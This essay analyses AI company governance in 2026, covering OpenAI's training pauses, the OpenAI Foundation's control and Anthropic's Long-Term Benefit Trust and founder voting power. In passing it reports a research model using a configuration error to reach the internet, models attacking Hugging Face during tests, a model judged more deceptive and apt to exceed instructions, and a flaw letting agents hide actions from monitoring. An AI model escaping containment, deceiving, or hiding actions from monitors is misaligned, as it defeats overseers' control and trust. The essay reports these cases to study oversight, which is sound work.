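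Anthropic held to one commitment at great risk while loosening another in the same week. The company said that the two decisions were unrelated, and it had been working on the new scaling policy for some time. Refusing the Pentagon's terms endangered revenue but didn't require Anthropic to stop building better models, whereas keeping the old scaling policy might have. Leaders who think a careful company has to stay near the front of the field would make both choices, but so would leaders whose main ambition was to build the technology first.

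### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its work more than once in the second half of 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and stopped any work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. These steps followed the Preparedness Framework, so the framework had bound the company in at least one expensive case, despite the clause about rivals. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution".

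By August 18, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimated its new monitoring would use computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Altman still expected to release a new model soon but said that the pause would affect later ones.

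The August pause came at an awkward time for the business. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic had taken in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, and some OpenAI investors were disappointed that the company wasn't catching up.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company again paused training of its most capable models and used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in the environments meant to contain the models. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It restarted training on October 1 with internet access barred but didn't announce this until October 23, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security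 overhaul* (2026). On October 29, four weeks after training restarted, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman, partly about three safety researchers he had dismissed, and asked him to keep the pause in place until there was independent oversight.

OpenAI also confirmed on September 28 that it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

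These decisions are better evidence of restraint than a statement of principles would be, because OpenAI gave up training time and a launch. Self-interest could still explain some of the decisions. After the Hugging Face incident, another serious breach might have led to lawsuits and new laws, and driven away business customers. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, so safety and profit partly coincided when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

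Some sceptics quoted in the Chinese report suspected marketing. Others wondered whether companies might use safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, which an outsider would find hard to detect. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September. If OpenAI could use idle training chips to serve customers, a pause would have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed. There is no direct evidence that a shortage of chips or a disappointing model caused any of the pauses, and the September pause followed a specific incident that OpenAI had little reason to invent.

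Altman also cited safety when he told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him calling this "an ill-advised moment to go public". Waiting would leave managers freer to delay models without worrying about a share price. It would also spare OpenAI from showing new investors its widening losses just as Anthropic was showing much faster growth. The pauses are weaker evidence about Altman himself, because he had little money to lose.

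The pauses were short, and OpenAI decided when each one ended. A harder test would be a pause long enough for a competitor to overtake OpenAI, or one that could end only when someone outside the company agreed.

### Whether a company can slow down alone

Anthropic and OpenAI both say a lasting slowdown must include their rivals. In September Altman discussed a voluntary pause with other laboratories at a staff meeting, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that developers might need to slow down as AI did more of the research and as monitoring became less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs" and for government measures that would change incentives and help companies monitor one another.

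In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever other companies do, but wants any further limits to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies want to reassure investors, so the tone of a prospectus is weak evidence of what its leaders would do in a crisis, but it does affect what shareholders will expect of them.

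The argument against slowing alone is strongest for long pauses. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead, and the danger comes from whichever company first builds a certain system. A two-month pause by the leader delays the system by two months, but a year-long pause delays it by only three, because the second company then builds it first. A company acting alone can therefore delay the system by at most about the length of its lead. Anthropic's claim that stopping would mostly change who is in front is right for the year-long pause but not for the two-month one. A short pause could be worthwhile if engineers knew how to use the time, and OpenAI's pauses show that a company can take one and remain a leading developer.

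The argument from competition hardly applies to accidents inside a company's own systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. The company could have prevented that by slowing the tests, no matter what its competitors were doing.

For the longer pauses, much depends on what each leader wants. Suppose the leaders of two companies each score the outcome at 2 if both race, 3 if both slow down, and 0 if they slow down while the other races. A leader who badly wants to be first might score racing while the other slows down at 4, and will race whatever the other does. A leader who cares mainly about safety might score it at 2, and would rather slow down if the other does too. But even this leader should slow down only if the chance of the other doing so is above two thirds, because slowing down is worth 3 times that chance and racing is worth 2 either way.

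A leader devoted to safety and one devoted to winning may both race to develop AI, and both may say publicly that they would slow down if everyone else did. They should respond differently to an agreement that others can check. The safety-minded leader benefits from inspections, which raise confidence that the other side is complying, while the ambitious leader would prefer an agreement that is easy to evade.

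On this measure, Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators counts in its favour. OpenAI has also allowed some inspection: in a pilot earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed its internal systems and found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October, according to Reuters. An agreement to slow down would need inspectors who could return to check such claims.

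Amodei's second essay on pacing the frontier goes beyond inspection and proposes laws that would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus presents using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan and warns that the company will lose to its rivals without it. A leader who cared only about the company's growth would have little reason to propose restricting this work, unless the limit hurt rivals more.

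A rule that made every company wait equally long might benefit Anthropic by preserving its lead, as would the slowdown in Amodei's first essay. But almost any workable slowdown would have this effect, because no leading company will agree to one that gives its lead to a rival. Amodei's support for the rule would be more revealing if it continued after Anthropic had fallen behind, when waiting would make it harder to catch up.

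## Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI decided for itself when to end each of its pauses in 2026. Legally, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, has final authority over such decisions. Its board appoints the for-profit company's directors, and one of its committees can stop the company from releasing a model. The Foundation is the nonprofit that Altman, Musk and others set up in 2015, but two restructurings have given investors and staff more to gain from OpenAI's success and reduced the nonprofit's role in decisions.

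### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Nobody could own a share of OpenAI until 2019, when it created a for-profit company whose investors and staff could earn a limited return. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get everything above the caps. Caps that high hardly affect ordinary business decisions, but they would have mattered if AGI had brought the enormous profits OpenAI thought possible. Investors who had reached their cap could then have lost money if the company took a gamble, but would have gained nothing if it succeeded.

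The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole business. Under the terms OpenAI announced in *OpenAI LP* (2019), only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the new company, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the board could have chosen not to sell AGI. The board dismissed Altman in 2023 but then had to reinstate him.

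In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a much bigger change, in which a public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business and a separate nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the restructuring on October 28. The table draws mainly on the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

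| Structure | What investors and staff could gain | What the nonprofit's board controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | No shares in OpenAI | Everything |
| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | Returns up to a cap | The whole business, including what to do with AGI |
| Proposal of December 2024 | Unlimited returns | No more than any minority shareholder |
| PBC, since October 2025 | Unlimited returns | The choice of the company's directors, safety and security decisions, and certain major changes |

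Removing the profit caps strengthened the financial motive of everyone with a stake, because they now share in every further dollar of value. It also changed the nonprofit's motives. The nonprofit used to own roughly 2% of the company and the right to all profits above the caps. It now owns ordinary shares, so it gains and loses in step with other investors. Not For Private Gain reaches no conclusion on whether this was a fair exchange, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed all the details of the old caps or of what the nonprofit received for giving them up.

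### The Foundation's legal powers

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's ordinary stock, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a right to remove them. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy and Aguilar, 2026) points out that the Foundation could sell its entire 26% and still choose the board.

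Selling its shares would make it harder for the Foundation to protect directors, however. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other votes must favor the removal, which is very unlikely. Without those shares, the Foundation would depend on holders of a third of the votes to protect a director who had put the mission before their profits, though it could still name the replacement.

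The memorandum with California's attorney general protects Class N against some indirect ways of weakening it. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets or, with an exception for some acquisitions, to create new stock that can vote on directors. But the attorney general left the decision to give up Class N to the Foundation's own board. If the board did give it up, the state would presumably get 21 days' notice and could go to court, but the memorandum gives it no veto.

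Delaware attached similar conditions to its decision not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions, which include advance notice of significant governance changes and access for the Foundation to the company's research, models and employees.

Both states also insisted that the Safety and Security Committee stay with the Foundation. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes the company's own safety thresholds. California's memorandum requires the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers is public.

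The missing definition of "safety and security" matters because the company's directors must ignore investors' profits on safety questions but may weigh those profits against the mission on anything else. Without a definition, it is unclear whether a military contract, or a budget that gives most of the company's chips to paying customers, would count as a safety question. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the wording of its Pentagon contract and to reveal whether the committee reviewed it.

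### How a disputed release would proceed

Suppose managers want to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Customers are waiting and a rival is about to launch, but the committee doubts that the safeguards will stop criminals from misusing the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the agreements with the two states determine what happens.

| Decision | Who makes it | What they know | Who can reverse it |
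|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to recommend release | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments | Staff reports on the model's abilities and safeguards | The chief executive |
| Whether to release | The chief executive or someone he designates | The group's advice and the commercial situation | The safety committee |
| Whether to halt the release | The safety committee | What managers send it and what it thinks to ask for | Perhaps the Foundation's full board |

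The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more tests or call for stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designated deputy appoints its members for one-year terms, so members who often object may worry about reappointment. The chief executive or deputy can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". This arrangement has a practical justification, since somebody has to decide when experts disagree.

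The committee has much stronger powers, but its members are part-time directors who are the last to consider the question. Kolter, its chair, may attend all meetings of the company's board. He has a right to whatever its directors regularly receive and anything else they get about safety, but not to information that managers never send to the board.

The Hugging Face incident involved several decisions of this kind. On June 27, OpenAI staff investigating suspicious activity by AI agents traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. Its remit covers development as well as release, but a test has no launch date to prompt a review.

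Suppose, to use invented figures, that staff notice 80% of serious dangers in time, half of those reach the committee, and the committee acts on 90% of what it hears. It then stops 36% of the dangers. Acting every time would raise that to only 40%, whereas hearing about 90% of the dangers staff noticed would raise it to about 65%. In this example, better information helps much more than a greater willingness to act.

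If the committee refuses to approve the release, the contract should bind the company. Managers could still argue that the issue isn't one of safety, or offer new safeguards and ask again. The Foundation's full board might also intervene. Boards normally choose who sits on their committees, and the memorandum requires notice to California if the committee's authority changes, but does not mention changes in its membership. But replacing members to push a model through would attract attention and risk a lawsuit. If managers defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss the chief executive, but it would risk a staff revolt like the one the board faced in 2023.

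Under the framework, OpenAI will halt development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had rated its Astra model as Critical without updating the framework, and argued that the company was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on September 3. It said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

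Those protections may have been good enough, but a committee will find it harder to show that a chief executive fell short of a standard if nobody wrote the standard down in advance. Kolter testified about the two delays in May, so they don't show how the committee handled Astra.

### Nearly identical boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on September 9, 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings as nonvoting observers. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors sat on both boards. The number with duties to both organizations has since grown by two, but the share serving only the Foundation has also risen, from 12.5% to 18%.

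A majority of the Foundation's board is six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to join them. If they wanted to remove a company director for neglecting the mission, they would be asking those nine to judge a colleague or themselves. Kolter's position as committee chair gives him more influence than his one vote in 11. But the agreements allow every committee member except the chair to serve on the company's board as well.

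OpenAI says it wanted the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance". A good argument for this is that directors who attend the company's meetings know its products and finances, while an entirely separate board might learn of problems even later. But someone who has just approved a launch plan as a company director is badly placed to review it for the Foundation. California's memorandum requires annual training for these directors on their two sets of duties. Outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer provide the training.

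Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director about seven weeks before the deadline, at least on the usual reading. Delaware asked for two directors who don't serve on the company's board. California asked for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter, and OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to serving only the Foundation. Both phrases suggest moving an existing director off the company's board. OpenAI instead added a new person, which brought in expertise but left every existing overlap between the two boards in place.

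OpenAI lists every director it had at the restructuring except Altman as independent. The *OpenAI Report Card*, produced by critics, notes that OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, also runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners, and that another director, Adam D'Angelo, owns shares in Cerebras, an OpenAI supplier. These ties don't show that either man has neglected the mission, but they give both a personal reason to want OpenAI to keep growing.

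### Judgements after one year

The report card's main conclusion is that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It argues that it was never realistic to expect a board with so much overlap to put the mission ahead of profit, and that a year of OpenAI's behaviour has proved this. It cites the Hugging Face incident, the closure of several safety teams and the removal of the word "safety" from the mission.

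Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The mission's wording changed in a tax form, not in the binding certificate. The report card also presents the closure of the Preparedness team as a fact. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence because it shows that oversight failed to prevent a serious accident, though it doesn't show that the overlapping boards were the reason.

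OpenAI says in *Built to benefit everyone* that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". That claim is about legal powers, while the critics mostly judge conduct, so both could be partly right. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. The committee's two requests for delay and OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion count against that description, but outsiders don't know how often the directors deferred to him.

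Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, takes a position between the two. She told Stokel-Walker that the terms are stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. She also doubts that directors who serve on both boards can easily resist commercial pressure, since "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Not For Private Gain likewise called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 proposal but a downgrade from the structure before it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to compare the outcome with that proposal, which offered the nonprofit far less, or with the earlier structure, which gave it far more.

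Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, that the Foundation still has enough power to harm investors and the mission together.

### Research on companies that foundations own

Charitable foundations control many large companies in Denmark, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied them for decades. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange. They found that those with foundation owners performed no worse than others, although economists might expect them to become inefficient because nobody can pocket a foundation's profits. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three co-authors found that such companies also changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

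In the study most relevant to OpenAI, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen followed 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured what they called "managerial distance", or how separate a foundation's board is from the company's management. Distance is smaller when the foundation's board and the company's board overlap. Companies whose foundations kept more distance performed better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance makes foundation directors behave more like owners, who judge managers by results, and less like colleagues.

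This weakens OpenAI's argument for having nearly the same people on both boards. If fragmented governance were very damaging, the Danish companies with the most separation should have done worse. The Danish evidence doesn't prove that overlap does harm, though, because successful companies may find it easier to set up separate boards.

The studies support only limited conclusions about the mission because they measure profit, stability and survival. None of them tested whether a foundation would make its company give up profit to protect outsiders, and a typical Danish foundation wants its company to prosper so that it can pay for research or charity. Danish foundation-owned companies also tend to be patient and cautious about debt, while OpenAI needs large sums from investors to cover its losses, which limits how patient its owner can be. American comparisons are scarce because tax law generally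 stops a private foundation and its insiders from owning more than 20% of a business, a limit that doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't legally a private foundation.

### A charity with nearly all its wealth in one company

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets. According to a New York Times report on its tax filing, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), $140.2 billion of this was in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion was in rights to more shares. If delaying a model cut the company's value by 4%, as in the earlier examples, the shares alone would lose $5.6 billion, more than 100 times the $41 million the Foundation gave away in 2025.

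The safety rule should prevent this loss from influencing the committee, whose members may consider only the mission. But the Foundation uses its money to pursue the mission, partly by funding medical research. A director could sincerely believe that $5.6 billion for curing diseases would benefit humanity more than three extra months of testing. The rule against considering stockholders' interests seems to exclude that reasoning, because the Foundation is a stockholder, but no court has ruled on this.

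The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares at a set price if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could reward speed where caution might serve the public better. The long period partly answers that objection, because a delay of a few months should have little effect on the final price. The warrant's reward for risk is a bigger problem. Suppose one strategy is certain to multiply the share price by eight, and another has equal chances of multiplying it by 14 or by two. The average is the same, but the warrant can pay out only under the riskier strategy.

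So far the Foundation has spent little of its wealth. Its spending in 2025 was small partly because it had owned its new shares for only about two months by the end of that year. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news brief from December 2026, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. A private foundation with the same assets would have to spend about 5% a year, or more than $8 billion.

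Some grants may also help the company. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to pay for their own partnerships from company funds. It raises the concern that the Foundation is covering costs that OpenAI would otherwise have paid.

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone specifically to oversee the company. Taylor described the Foundation in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The Foundation could change this quickly because it can demand reasonable help from the company's employees at no charge. If the two sides disagree about how much help it needs, the Foundation's board decides. Borrowed employees would still depend on the company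 for their careers, so the Foundation would probably do better to hire its own.

The Foundation could also sell some of its shares over several years and invest the money elsewhere. Its charitable work would then lose less money when the committee delays a model, and its Class N shares would still let it appoint the company's directors. But the Foundation would gain less from any further rise in OpenAI's value, and it would have fewer votes to defend a director whom other shareholders wanted to remove.

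## Anthropic's trust, founder voting power, and companies with no mission body

Caution that lowers OpenAI's value costs the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars on paper, but Anthropic's mission body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, would lose nothing if caution lowered Anthropic's value. The trust owns a single share with no claim on profits, and its trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had become a trustee. The trust's main power is choosing most of Anthropic's directors, and the company's public offering in November 2026 changed who can take that power away.

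### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven board seats | No |
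| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. The founders therefore can't choose the whole board, but they can win every vote that goes to shareholders at large. Selling more stock doesn't reduce their voting power, which stayed at 50.1% when the underwriters bought an extra 147 million Class A shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026).

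The seven founders can use this vote only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A stock, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So if six founders remained and split three against three, ordinary shareholders would decide. The founder share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven still at the company, which would require five to leave. If exactly three were left, any two of them, possibly the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, could direct a majority of the general vote.

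The non-voting share class limits the influence of the companies with the most commercial power over Anthropic. Zinner (2026), citing the final prospectus in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, before a slight dilution. Neither can use those shares to elect a director. Suppliers do have contractual rights, including over when Anthropic can draw on their financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner notes that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

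### Who the trustees are and how they use their power

The trust has five positions, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, before an appointment. This gives management a chance to object, but not a veto. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the stock exchange's rules would normally require independent directors on that committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

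The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The founders' influence over the membership may have faded since. Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained in October 2026. Existing trustees had picked the three who were serving with him: Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs.

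None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who now serves on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was a trustee until 2024. Technical knowledge would help trustees judge whether managers had tested a model properly, but they can ask for advice on that. Experience of running large institutions may be more useful for recognising when a chief executive is withholding information.

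In 2026 the trust also left some of its power unused for months. Anthropic announced on April 14 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board, a date that Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, highlights in his account of the trust's influence. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter. The trustees may simply have needed time to find a good candidate. But for about five months, their appointees held only three of the six occupied seats. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have settled a dispute over a model if it had split the board evenly that summer.

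The trust's majority is narrow even with every seat filled. It chooses four of the seven seats, but one of those choices needs additional approval, so it can fill only three on its own.

### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust so that it could be changed, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original rules for doing so. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, with the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required majority would grow over time because the company expected to need firmer commitments as its technology became more powerful.

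That failsafe drew opposite reactions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated it as a sign that the trust might be unable to do anything stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter, the Harvard scholars who worry about mission bodies with too much power, liked it for much the same reason. Fortune called the failsafe a "kill switch" in June 2026.

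The public offering moved this power towards people inside the company. In September Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees stock that would break ties on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. On that reading, neither group can do so alone, and outside investors can't do so without the founders. If the old rule allowing changes agreed by trustees and stockholders survives, the founders also control the stockholders' decision, since they can outvote all other stockholders.

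In a hypothetical vote, the trust's directors have blocked a profitable model, and some of the founders want to strip the trust of its right to choose directors. They need the founder share and two thirds of the votes of 6,000 employees, who have one vote each. The number of employees and the required majority are invented.

1. The seven founders decide how to cast their share. Four are in favour and three against, so all of its votes go in favour.
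2. The employees vote 3,900 to 2,100 in favour. That is 65%, just short of two thirds, so the trust keeps its power.
3. Three hundred of the employees who voted against are unhappy that the proposal came so close, and leave to join rival companies.
4. The founders try again and nobody else has changed their mind. The result is 3,900 to 1,800, or 68%, and the trust loses its power.

The third step matters because employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a competitor, according to documents filed with the prospectus (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic wouldn't want a rival's staff voting on its affairs. But the rule also means that employees who resign in protest over a vote and join a competitor can make it easier for the side they oppose to win.

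Staff support for Altman helped decide the 2023 dispute at OpenAI, and Anthropic's rules give employees a formal version of that power. Employees might use it to protect the trust, particularly if they joined because they were worried about AI, but many also own stock that would gain value from a successful launch.

If the founders or the company broke the trust's rules, someone would have to sue to enforce the trust agreement. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founder share can all do so. Outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year, and they must stay above that level until the case ends (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). At least a third of Anthropic's stock has no vote. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that analysts expected before the sale, a tenth of the rest would be worth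 up to about $100 billion, so few investors could qualify, even as a group. Outside shareholders keep their other legal rights, but they would mostly depend on the trustees to enforce the agreement.

### A dispute over a risky release

Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new Claude model is very good at breaking into computer networks. A competitor already sells a model nearly as capable, and managers want to release Claude with safeguards that some testers consider too weak.

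Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are good enough. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create most of the danger, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. This gives the trustees a veto when the company relies on the excuse that competition makes most tempting. OpenAI's policy allows a similar argument about rivals but gives no equivalent role to an independent body.

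Managers could avoid that veto by arguing that their safeguards are adequate regardless of what competitors do. Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds. If the chief executive decides which kind of argument he is making, he has much influence over whether the trustees vote.

Without that vote, the trust has to work through the directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the prospectus gives the trustees no role in daily management or in setting strategy. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both of their board seats, which is reassuring because neither man owes his place to the founders. But the committee helps oversee safety, whereas OpenAI's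 can halt a release on its own authority. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule giving Anthropic's board the final say on a dangerous model.

The board could still order a delay and dismiss a chief executive who refused. If the three directors whom the founders elect all wanted to release the model, the trust's four directors would all have to vote against them to stop it. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of resisting, all four would resist only 41% of the time. If one of the other three directors had an even chance of joining them, the board would stop the release 61% of the time. An open-minded director in one of the founders' seats could therefore matter almost as much as another loyal director in one of the trust's seats.

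The trust can generally remove its directors and choose new ones if they give in, but it would have to find willing candidates while customers waited. It might also learn of the problem too late. The charter in force before the offering entitled the trust to advance notice of some major events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but that right doesn't obviously cover an ordinary launch.

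Anthropic wouldn't have to go ahead with a launch for financial reasons, at least at first. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, any AI company should work out what a 90-day delay would cost. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, or about $17 billion per 90 days if the payments are evenly spread. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private share sale on the same day. It could pay its bills through a long delay, though it would lose revenue and perhaps customers.

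If the board stopped the release, the founders could accept the decision or ask the staff to help them overrule the trust. They might win, but the vote would make the disagreement hard to hide, and regulators and customers would learn that the company's own trustees thought the model was dangerous. The override may therefore be most useful to the founders as a threat. Trustees who know they could lose their powers in a vote might choose more accommodating directors to avoid one.

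### The case for founder control and the case against it

Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the offering that the founders' extra votes would help insulate them from outside shareholders. Investors who want faster returns could otherwise press for quicker launches, and according to the theory of amoral drift, many would do so even if they cared about safety.

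However, the trust already protected a majority of the board from investors. The founder share mainly adds protection in other votes, most importantly for the mission a vote to end the trust. Under the old rules, a large enough group of profit-minded stockholders could have ended it. The founders can now stand in their way, which is the best argument for giving them so much power.

The founders could have had that protection without the power to weaken the trust themselves. A narrower founder share might have carried only a veto over attempts to weaken the trust. Anthropic's founders instead got a majority of the general vote, three board seats and a part in overruling the trustees. Two of them also run the company and control much of what the trustees hear. Frazier called relying on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The arrangement also depends on the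 character of the founders, whom the trustees most need to be able to refuse.

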